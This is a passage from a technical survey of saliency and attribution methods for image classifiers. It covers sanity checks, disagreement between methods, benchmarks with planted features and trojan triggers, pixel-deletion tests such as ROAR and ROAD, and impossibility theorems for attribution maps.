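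The test is also too easy to pass. A program that returned new random pixels every time would score perfectly, with a correlation near zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that DeepLIFT and the methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. With Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation was near zero once the last layer was random. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a method may pass partly because its maps have become noise. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström et al., 2024) proposed two remedies. One averages out the noise by sampling before comparing the maps. The other replaces the comparison with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is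 random.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran a similar test on a newer architecture, a vision transformer called HiT. Its maps changed strongly when the network was randomised from the deepest layer upwards, so they pass the test, but this doesn't show how positive-only LRP would do on an ordinary transformer. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations instead of the maps, using a distance between the distributions of routes that scores take through the network. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where the finished maps looked alike. The backward pass can therefore contain information about the weights that a user cannot recover from the heat map, because the routes have been added up into one number per pixel.

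Failing these tests is therefore more informative than passing them. A method that gives nearly the same map for every class cannot explain why the network chose one class over another, but maps that differ between classes may still be wrong.

### Equal probabilities, different maps

Gradients pass the randomisation test but have the opposite fault, because of the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, take any function g(x) and add it to every logit. The new probability of class c is

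exp(s(c) + g) / Σₖ exp(s(k) + g) = exp g × exp s(c) / (exp g × Σₖ exp s(k)) = P(c).

The new network gives every image the same class probabilities as the original, but the gradient of every logit shifts by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two classes with logits (2x₁, 0). The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)), so only the first pixel matters. Adding g = −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits gives (5x₂, −2x₁ + 5x₂). Their difference is still 2x₁, so the probabilities do not change. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0) to (0, 5), so the map now marks only the second pixel, which has no effect on the probabilities.

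Other methods are also affected if they explain a logit. At the image (1, 1) with a black baseline, the attributions from occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all change from (2, 0) to (0, 5). Training does not rule out such a g. The usual loss function depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both networks, although a penalty on large weights may favour one of them.

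It is then puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits contain an implicit model of the images. If we read exp s(c) as a measure of how typical an image is of class c, the logit's gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with a penalty that pulled the implicit model towards the real distribution of images, and another with a penalty that pushed it away.

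The two versions reached similar accuracy, 72.2% and 74.9%, against 78.0% for the ordinary network. The team then started from random images, used each network's logit gradients to raise the logit of an intended class, and gave the results to a separately trained classifier. It recognised the intended class in 73% of cases for the well-aligned version, 16% for the misaligned one and 59% for the ordinary network. The misaligned version also had the noisiest gradient maps, which were the worst at finding pixels that could be replaced without loss of accuracy. A logit gradient can therefore look convincing because the network models images well, which it doesn't need to do to classify them. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation.

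### What explaining probabilities repairs

The freedom to choose g disappears if we explain a quantity that g cannot alter. For the logarithm of the probability, the gradient is

∇ log P(c) = ∇s(c) − Σₖ P(k)∇s(k).

Adding ∇g to every logit's gradient adds ∇g to the first term and subtracts it again in the second, because the probabilities sum to 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same cancellation for the probability itself. The difference between two logits works as well. In the two-class example, at x₁ = 0:

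| Quantity explained | Gradient with logits (2x₁, 0) | Gradient after adding g |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| First logit minus second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability of first class | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probability of first class | (½, 0) | (½, 0) |

This settles the objection for exact changes to the logits, but each alternative has a drawback. Probabilities saturate, so their gradients can nearly vanish. At x₁ = 5, the first class has probability 0.99995, and the gradients of the probability and its logarithm are both about 0.00009, while the logit difference still has a gradient of 2. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that Grad-CAM, which suffers from vanishing gradients, may do better with logits, and that Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a whole path, should use probabilities.

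A logit difference does not saturate in this way, but it requires choosing a second class to compare against. With logits (2x₁, 3x₂, 0), the gradient is (2, −3) for the first class against the second and (2, 0) for the first against the third, and each is correct for its own comparison.

Predictions also hardly constrain slopes, which is a deeper problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Explaining a different output doesn't remove this freedom, because the ripple changes the probabilities too, though by too little for a user to notice.

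A small ripple in a network's output can greatly change its Integrated Gradients map, even though the method averages gradients over a path. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000 × (x₁ − x₂)) to a logit difference changes the map for the image (1, 1), computed from a black baseline, by (10, −10). Along the straight path from the baseline to the image, x₁ equals x₂, so the ripple is zero, but its partial derivatives are 10 and −10. The completeness axiom still holds because the changes sum to zero. Occlusion and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline use only differences between outputs, so the same ripple can change each of their scores by at most 0.002.

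### Shifted pixels, rearranged layers and software settings

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed how pixels are encoded by adding a constant to every input, then adjusted the network's first-layer biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks therefore gave the same output for every picture. For example, let f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ for pixels between 0 and 1. If a second network receives each pixel minus 1, as z₁ and z₂, it has to compute 2z₁ + z₂ + 3 to give the same output. The picture (1, 0) becomes (0, −1), and both outputs are 2.

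The gradient is (2, 1) for both networks. Gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by its pixel value, gives (2, 0) for the original and (0, −1) for the shifted version, so the credit moves to the other pixel. Integrated Gradients does the same if the baseline is zero in both encodings, because zero means black in one and white in the other. With a black baseline in both, it gives (2, 0) each time. Specifying the baseline as a picture instead of a number therefore fixes this failure for Integrated Gradients, but gradient times input has no baseline to correct.

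Rearranging the layers causes a failure that a better baseline cannot repair. A very small case shows how the positive-only LRP rule breaks implementation invariance. For pixels that are never negative, the networks

max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂)

both output x₁. At (1, 1) the rule gives (1, 0) for the single unit. In the two-unit network it ignores the negative contribution of the second unit, sends all the credit to the first and splits it evenly between the pixels, which gives (½, ½). Half of the credit goes to a pixel that never affects the output.

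LRP's basic rule, which also counts negative contributions, gives (1, 0) for both. Sarpong and Commey report that a close variant of this rule equals gradient times input in networks with rectified linear units and no biases, so within that class it shares the gradient's invariance. DeepLIFT passed Sixt and colleagues' randomisation test but gives different maps for equivalent networks, so a method can have one of the two faults without the other.

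A map can change with the software settings even when the network's weights stay the same. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, found that many methods are highly sensitive to settings that users choose by habit or trial and error, and that changing only the random seed can change the explanation. Maps were more stable for classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the pixels.

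For the saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), SmoothGrad's scores vary with the amount of noise, just as LIME's vary with the kernel width. Averaged over many noisy copies, each pixel's score is almost exactly 0 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.08 when it is 0.5, and 0.24 when it is 1. With only ten copies at a standard deviation of 0.5, 44% of random seeds give both pixels a score of exactly 0, and the rest give each pixel at least 0.1.

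Using more copies would reduce the dependence on the seed, but it would require more computation, and someone would still have to choose the right amount of noise. Bansal and colleagues also found that accuracy scores averaged over a dataset did not reveal this sensitivity. A method's benchmark result can therefore stay steady while its map for one patient's scan changes from run to run.

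## Whether methods agree with one another and with known answers

Two attribution methods applied to the same prediction often produce different maps. Comparing maps shows how often methods disagree but not which maps are right, because two methods can disagree without either being wrong, or agree because they share a flaw. To test the maps, researchers have trained classifiers that must rely on a planted feature, and have removed the pixels a map ranks highest to see how the prediction changes.

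### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their job. Of these, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare raw scores, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of the output. They look instead at which features come out on top, in what order and with which sign. The team turned these habits into six measures:

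- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same rank.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

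Suppose one map ranks a dog's muzzle, ear and collar in that order, all with positive scores. Another ranks the muzzle first, the collar second and the ear third, with a negative score only for the collar. For k = 3, feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is ⅔, and both rank agreement and signed rank agreement are ⅓.

For images, the team explained the predictions of an 18-layer network on 1,449 photographs. They first compared LIME with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by a LIME-style regression, using labelled segments of each photograph as the features. The two methods agreed well on all six measures, with scores from 0.82 for signed rank agreement to 0.95 for feature agreement. Pairs of gradient-based methods, which score single pixels, disagreed strongly. For example, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, about what two random orderings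 would give.

The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that either is right. Both use the same kind of regression with different weights, so if hiding a segment distorts one method's result, it probably distorts the other's too.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies to compare pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a defendant's risk score from seven features. For each pair of methods, the team picked the defendant for whom the two rankings were most similar. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to choose between explanations, their most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a newer paper (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition (32%).

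Fourteen participants said they encounter such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them resolve the conflicts with a personal rule, such as using a favourite method or the one with better documentation. Five had no way of resolving them, and two try to measure faithfulness. The sample is small and the task used tabular data rather than images, but relying on intuition is worrying with any kind of data. An engineer who did so would have rejected the map that marked the source tag beside the horse, even though that was the map worth investigating.

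### Why methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a mathematical reason for much of the disagreement. They show that eight common methods all replace the classifier f by a simple function g, usually a linear one, that imitates f around the image x₀. Each method picks the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution Z.

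Here ξ is a random alteration of the image, Z is the neighbourhood (which alterations occur, and how often), and ℓ measures how far g is from f on the altered image. The input gradient uses vanishingly small noise, SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise of a chosen size, and Integrated Gradients dims the image by a random factor. These three methods match the slope of f. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch whole features off and match its output.

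The saturated function min(1, x₁ + x₂) from the first section shows what follows from this. At the image (1, 1), the gradient map is (0, 0) and the Integrated Gradients map is (½, ½). If we read each map as a linear function, it predicts how far the score will fall when the pixels change:

| Change to the image | True fall | Gradient's prediction | Integrated Gradients' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
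| Dim one pixel by 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Blacken one pixel | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blacken both pixels | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No linear function gets all three rows right, because one that predicts no fall for either pixel alone must predict no fall for both. Han and colleagues generalise this into a "no free lunch" theorem. If the best simple function for the whole input space has a largest error of d, then any explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has a largest error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For the saturated function, the best linear function is ¼ + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is off by ¼ at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Any linear explanation therefore mispredicts the score of some two-pixel image by at least ¼. The bad neighbourhood may not contain any images that occur in practice, so the theorem rules out a universally best method but not a good one for a stated purpose.

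Two methods can thus disagree because they measure different quantities. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the image (1, 0.5), the gradient is (2, 1), while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives (2, 0.5). The gradient measures how fast the score changes with each pixel, and Integrated Gradients measures how much each pixel added compared with black. Han and colleagues prefer methods that return a linear model's own weights, which for inputs like pixels favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. That preference seems too strong, because someone who wants to know how much each pixel contributed in a particular image has good reason to use Integrated Gradients.

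Two computations with the same neighbourhood, loss and type of simple function should give the same map. If they don't, the cause is a bug or too few samples. A map is also wrong if it contradicts a known fact about the classifier, for instance by crediting a pixel with an effect on the output that it doesn't have. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit Han and colleagues' framework, so when their maps differ from those of methods that do, users can't assume that a different neighbourhood is the reason.

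A user who knows the neighbourhood still needs to know how well g fits there. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a complex decision function unless we also assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree more. This could help if the models become closer to linear, since many methods give the same result on linear functions. But it does not help an engineer who needs to explain a network already in use, and the map the methods agree on can still be wrong.

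A method can also disagree with itself on two images that look the same. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites two earlier papers in which imperceptible changes to an image altered the map. The general reason is curvature. Where the decision function bends sharply, its slope turns quickly even if its value hardly moves. For example, let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 100(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

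At (0.50, 0.50) the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.52, 0.49) the score is still 0.5, but the gradient is (0, 2), so all the credit moves to the other pixel. Both gradients are correct, but taking either one as the reason for the prediction is misleading, so some researchers look for explanations with certified stability.

### Tests with planted features

To judge which map is right, we need to know which features the classifier uses. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class is not enough, because the network may still use the animal in the picture. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to earlier benchmarks, including the one in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019). In one such dataset, dogs and birds each had their own kind of background, and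 a correct map was supposed to highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network could reach high accuracy using the animal alone.

They collected 1,200 photographs for each of several bird species and took pairs of species that are easy to confuse. To remove the other clues, they reassigned every label by a coin flip, so the bird itself carried no information about the label. They then altered the images of one of the new classes by blurring them, changing their brightness or hue, adding noise or stamping a watermark. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%. Its chance of reaching 95% on a test set of 200 images is below 10⁻⁴³, so any network that accurate must be using the alteration.

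The team trained 100 networks, and 70 of them exceeded 95%. They computed the share of the map's total absolute score that fell inside the altered region for each of those 70. They counted the same region in unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is also a clue. A correct map should put nearly all of its score in that region.

None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently marked the right region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its score in a region that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would place 40% there and a perfect one 100%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to perfect. Most methods did better when the clue was a watermark's presence than when it was its absence. LIME, for instance, can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one. SHAP also did worse when the watermark was less visible, yet engineers need maps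 most for artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

The score is strict because faint noise over a large area adds up. If a watermark covers 2% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as the others, only 17% of the total falls on the watermark, yet a person would spot it at once. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that a user would be misled. A more serious failing is a score that doesn't rise as the network learns to depend on the alteration. In that test, only SHAP on watermarks improved steadily.

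Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network output a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. They pasted a small patch, such as a smiley emoji, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. The emoji then made a 50-layer network classify 95.8% of validation images as "bullfrog", and a clownfish patch made it classify 93.3% as "albatross". Each patch covered about 8% of the picture, and the network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

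The team then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing triggers, for this network and an older 19-layer one, and correlated each map with the outline of the patch. They included an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. The gradient, LIME and three others did somewhat better on average, and the remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, did not.

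The test suits occlusion, since covering one region at a time works well for finding one compact patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion does poorly with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several. The test is also easier than real use for every method, because the engineer already has images that contain the trigger. Someone who doesn't know about a trojan may never see such an image. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but only the first did better on average than the edge detector. If the two used the same features and baseline, their disagreement is an error, probably from too few samples.

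Newer benchmarks extend this idea. *Feature salience* (2026) tests five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, on images with changed watermarks or lightness, and compares them with baselines that don't use the model. According to its title, explanations are driven by how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task, which agrees with the results for the edge detector. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses small hand-built models instead of trained ones, so the right attributions follow from the models' formulas, though they also depend on a baseline input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance by the effect of intervening on it. Either kind of benchmark must define "important" before it can mark any map as wrong, which gives an advantage to methods that share its definition.

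### Deleting pixels

Most evaluations use ordinary classifiers, with no planted feature. The deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and plots the probability of the class as they are removed. A good map should make the curve drop early. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the curve rise early.

Both tests can penalise a correct map. With min(1, x₁ + x₂), removing either white pixel first leaves the score at 1, so deletion makes that pixel look useless. Zhou and colleagues point out that this happens with any function that needs just one of two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues raised another objection to such tests, which *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also notes. When performance falls on images full of grey holes, we can't tell whether information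 was missing or the input was unfamiliar.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar holes in the image. Its method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the same share of top-ranked pixels from every image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. The new networks have trained on images with holes, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held useful information. The paper checked this on artificial data with known informative features, where accuracy did not fall until ROAR began to delete those features.

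On photographs, several methods ranked pixels little better than chance, according to the summary of the original experiments in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that retrained networks kept their original accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until 70% of the pixels were removed. This happened with Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks.

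But retraining changes what the test measures. The earlier classifier uses only x₁. If x₂ is always a copy of x₁ in the data, the network retrained after ROAR deletes x₁ learns to use x₂ and does just as well, so a map that correctly highlights x₁ fails the test. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of which features matter in the dataset, more than in the particular model.

Retraining also lets the new network use the positions of the deleted pixels as clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had warned of this possibility, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels were deleted but contain no pixel values. It classified CIFAR-10 with almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that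 saw the full images. This could explain much of the puzzling 70% result, since the retrained networks may have recognised the shapes of the deleted regions.

Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after deletion and filling. Rong and colleagues split the information that x′ carries about the class into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term is the information the remaining pixels provide once we know the mask, and it is the only one the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add for someone who has already seen x′. If the holes are plainly visible, the third term is zero, so the second counts in full.

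Suppose two equally common classes differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map deletes exactly that object. With a grey fill, the terms sum to 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The retrained network can always identify the class from the position of the hole, so the perfect map gets the worst possible score. With a fill that hides the hole completely, the terms sum to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the map correctly gets the best possible score.

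ROAD ("remove and debias"), the team's alternative, makes it hard to see which pixels are missing. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where missing pixels are next to each other, it solves their equations together. The team tested this by ranking eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most relevant pixels first and once by deleting the least relevant first. With retraining and a fixed fill colour, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, and one method came first of four in one order and last in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

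The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which reduces the computation to about 1% of ROAR's, and evaluates the original network, which the maps are supposed to explain.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAD still favours blurry maps, as ROAR does. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* support this for ROAR, because smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its ROAR result level with those of the best methods. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, so a test that rewards blurring partly measures something other than that information.

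### Conflicting rankings and the current leaders

These tests don't rank attribution methods in even roughly the same order, as they would if they measured one property. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares rankings by ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion and finds that they usually conflict. It also reports that Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map, can outscore leading methods on existing measures. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), one published measure could not separate real attribution maps from random ones. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025), which used tasks built from logical rules, the rankings changed with the measure and the rule even though the models were 100% accurate, so classifier mistakes can't explain the changes.

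Han and colleagues' theory predicts some of this conflict. On a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 features of a country, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. Each group did best on the kind of change it uses to compute its own scores, so the choice of alteration largely determines which method ranks highest. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* identifies other choices that affect the result for images, such as how many pixels to alter at once and whether to track the predicted class or the true one.

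*Learn to Rank* (2026) claims that its method, which learns to rank image regions by importance, had the best overall faithfulness in a comparison using vision transformers on ImageNet. The paper averaged results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills, which makes the result less dependent on any one fill. However, the method's own developers produced the scores, and they still relied on deletion and insertion.

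Other tests favored other methods. SHAP did best on the altered bird photographs and occlusion on the trojans. Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image was among the best in ROAD, while Grad-CAM and a learned-mask method led the ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10. These studies compared different sets of methods on different networks, so their results can't be merged into one ranking, but they give no reason to trust any single method in every setting. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness measure all predicted practical usefulness poorly.

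Zhou and colleagues instead recommend that, before explaining the real classifier, an engineer train another one that must use a known feature, such as a timestamp in the corner of an X-ray, and check whether the chosen method finds it. A method that misses the timestamp is a poor choice for that job. Finding it shows that the method can detect that kind of artefact in that kind of network, though it may still miss a fainter one.

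## Impossibility results for attribution methods

Tests with planted features or deleted pixels only evaluate particular methods on particular networks, so a better method might still pass them all. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on every method that is linear and satisfies the completeness axiom, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For some basic questions about a network, using the maps from such a method is no better than tossing a coin. Other theorems cover further pairs of properties that no map can combine for every model.

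### Reading a map as a hypothesis test

People use heat maps to infer something about a network, and Bilodeau and colleagues treat that inference as a hypothesis test. The user states a supposed behaviour, such as "the dog score rises when this pixel gets brighter", and a contrasting one, such as "the dog score falls". A rule then uses the map to accept or reject the first behaviour. The rule can be as simple as checking the sign of one pixel's attribution or as complicated as another neural network, and it may involve chance.

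As before, specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of correctly accepting the supposed behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of correctly rejecting it. Someone who ignores the map and rejects with probability r has a specificity of 1 − r and a sensitivity of r, which always add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on maps from these methods can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

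A rule that detects at least 90% of the contrasting cases for every model must therefore have a specificity of at most 10%. The result applies to three common uses of attribution maps: describing how the output behaves near an image, checking whether a network relies on a spurious feature, and advising someone how to change an unfavourable decision.

### Three functions with the same score

A network with a single input shows why this happens. Let the image be t = 1 and the baseline t = 0, and let

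f(t) = v × [max(0, t − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − t)].

The bracket equals |t − 0.5|, so two hidden units with rectified linear activations are enough to compute f. Changing the output weight v gives three networks:

| Output weight v | Output at t = 0 | Output at t = 1 | Attribution | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one input, the completeness axiom fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is 0 for all three networks. But near the image, the first network's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays flat.

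Suppose a user who sees a score of 0 rejects the claim "the output rises" with probability r. The first network's output rises, so the user correctly accepts the claim with probability 1 − r, and specificity is at most 1 − r. The second network's output falls, so the user correctly rejects the claim with probability r, and sensitivity is at most r. Therefore, specificity ≤ 1 − r ≤ 1 − sensitivity. This bound holds for any rule the user applies to the score, because both networks give the same score. The third network creates the same problem for a user deciding whether the classifier ignores the pixel.

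Nonzero scores have the same problem. The function 3 − 8t + 10 × max(0, t − 0.5) drops from 3 to −1 over the first half of the range, then climbs to 0 with a slope of 2. Its attribution at t = 1 is −3, although brightening the pixel raises the output. We can give a function any slope near the image and still produce any attribution we like by changing the function's values nearer the baseline.

### The two assumptions

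The theorem's two assumptions make this construction possible. First, the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. For a method that averages over many baselines, only some need to lie outside. Second, the class of models must include functions that behave identically near the image but take different values elsewhere. Linear models fail this condition. For f(t) = wt + b, the attribution in the example is w, so its sign correctly shows whether the output rises. Networks with rectified linear units meet the condition easily, because each extra hidden unit can add a bend.

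Linearity extends the argument to many pixels. If a model is a sum of one-pixel functions, g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), then Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each pixel from its own function. For a fixed baseline x′, the completeness axiom sets the score of pixel i to gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ). Replacing gᵢ with any of the three functions above changes no score in the map, so the other pixels' scores don't help either.

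One possible response is to move the baseline closer to the input. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which draws its reference points from near the input and still satisfies the Shapley axioms. In the three-function example, however, reference points spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 have an average output equal to f(1), so all three scores are still 0. Such a score can distinguish a local peak from a local dip, but not a rise from a fall. A single baseline at 0.9 does distinguish the three functions, with scores of 0.1, −0.1 and 0, but each score is just the difference between the network's outputs on two inputs, which the user could compute without an attribution method.

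### How often maps mislead in practice

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution maps might still work on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For the images, they treated single pixels as features and sampled ten of them. On the image datasets, inferences from every method they tested were close to chance. Nobody had designed these networks to defeat attribution methods, so the failure is not limited to contrived functions.

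They also have an average-case result for a simple class of polynomials, where the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Guessing would be wrong half the time, but even a 25% error rate is poor for someone deciding whether to raise or lower a feature.

Average error depends heavily on the models and the baseline. For example, for random quadratics f(t) = at + bt², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the attribution at t = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope there for 10% of functions when the baseline is 0 and for 35% when it is −1. Average-case figures are hard to carry over to a trained network because its function doesn't come from a known distribution.

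One objection to the image experiments is that people don't read a heat map one pixel at a time, so a map could be useless for single pixels and still mark the right part of the picture. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* gives the example of a bicycle, which remains recognisable if any single pixel is missing but is much harder to identify if a whole wheel is missing.

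*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to score groups of pixels instead of individual pixels. Suppose a model multiplies ten pixels together, and all of them equal 1. Removing one or more pixels lowers the output from 1 to 0. If each pixel gets its own score, giving every pixel 0.2 is one of the best choices for minimising the total error over all possible deletions. These scores predict a fall of 0.2 for removing one pixel and 2 for removing all ten, but the true fall is 1 in both cases. A single score of 1 for the whole group predicts every deletion correctly. The paper proves that a polynomial built from m groups of interacting pixels needs at most m group scores to achieve zero error.

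The smallest possible total error, computed for products of up to 20 pixels, grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The number of possible deletions grows even faster, so the average error per deletion falls, from about 0.25 for ten pixels to about 0.18 for 20.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also applies to larger features, because t in the three functions could be the brightness of a whole wheel. Using larger features might still raise the success rate on ordinary networks, but the single-pixel experiments can't show whether it does. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against promising that a map will be right than against using one to find a region worth testing. Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps in this second way to find the source tag beside the horse, then confirmed the finding by editing the pictures.

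### Which methods the theorem exempts

The gradient doesn't satisfy the completeness axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can be used to answer sufficiently local questions correctly. The slopes in the table above distinguish all three networks. How local a question must be depends on how quickly the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of brightness, a slope of s at the image keeps its sign for a distance of at least |s|/M.

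That distance can be tiny. The slope of the ripple described earlier, 0.001 × sin(10,000x), changes sign about every 0.0003. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record is about 0.004. The gradient can therefore be wrong about the effect of even the smallest change such a file can record, although it is correct for much smaller changes.

Sarpong and Commey read the theorem as a choice of which axioms to keep. Some developers have given up completeness. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method that avoids both axioms, so its scores for parts of an input don't have to add up to the prediction. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls the completeness and sensitivity axioms "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. It first defines explanations for functions that equal 1 inside a region and 0 outside it,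 then adds these explanations up to cover more complex models.

The theorem doesn't apply to a method that violates one of its axioms, but that doesn't make the method informative. For example, a method that gives every pixel a score of 7 violates the completeness axiom and is useless. A new method still needs its own proof that users can infer something from its maps.

### Running the network instead

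Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. Some questions need very few runs. For example, an engineer can check whether the dog score rises when one pixel becomes 0.1 brighter by brightening that pixel and comparing the outputs before and after. The answer is exact and requires no assumption about the network.

Questions about combinations of changes are harder. Suppose the user asks whether any setting of ten pixels, each within a permitted range, can raise the output to a target. The engineer can try random settings within those ranges, run the network on each, and answer "yes" if one reaches the target. That setting proves the "yes", but a "no" is wrong if successful settings exist and the sample missed them all.

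To limit that risk, the method needs a Lipschitz assumption, which bounds the model's slope. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel, and the best setting beats the target by m. Then every setting within m/L of the best one in each pixel also reaches the target. These settings form a small cube around the peak. If the cube lies inside the box and each side is a fraction c of the box's width, n random runs find a successful setting with probability at least

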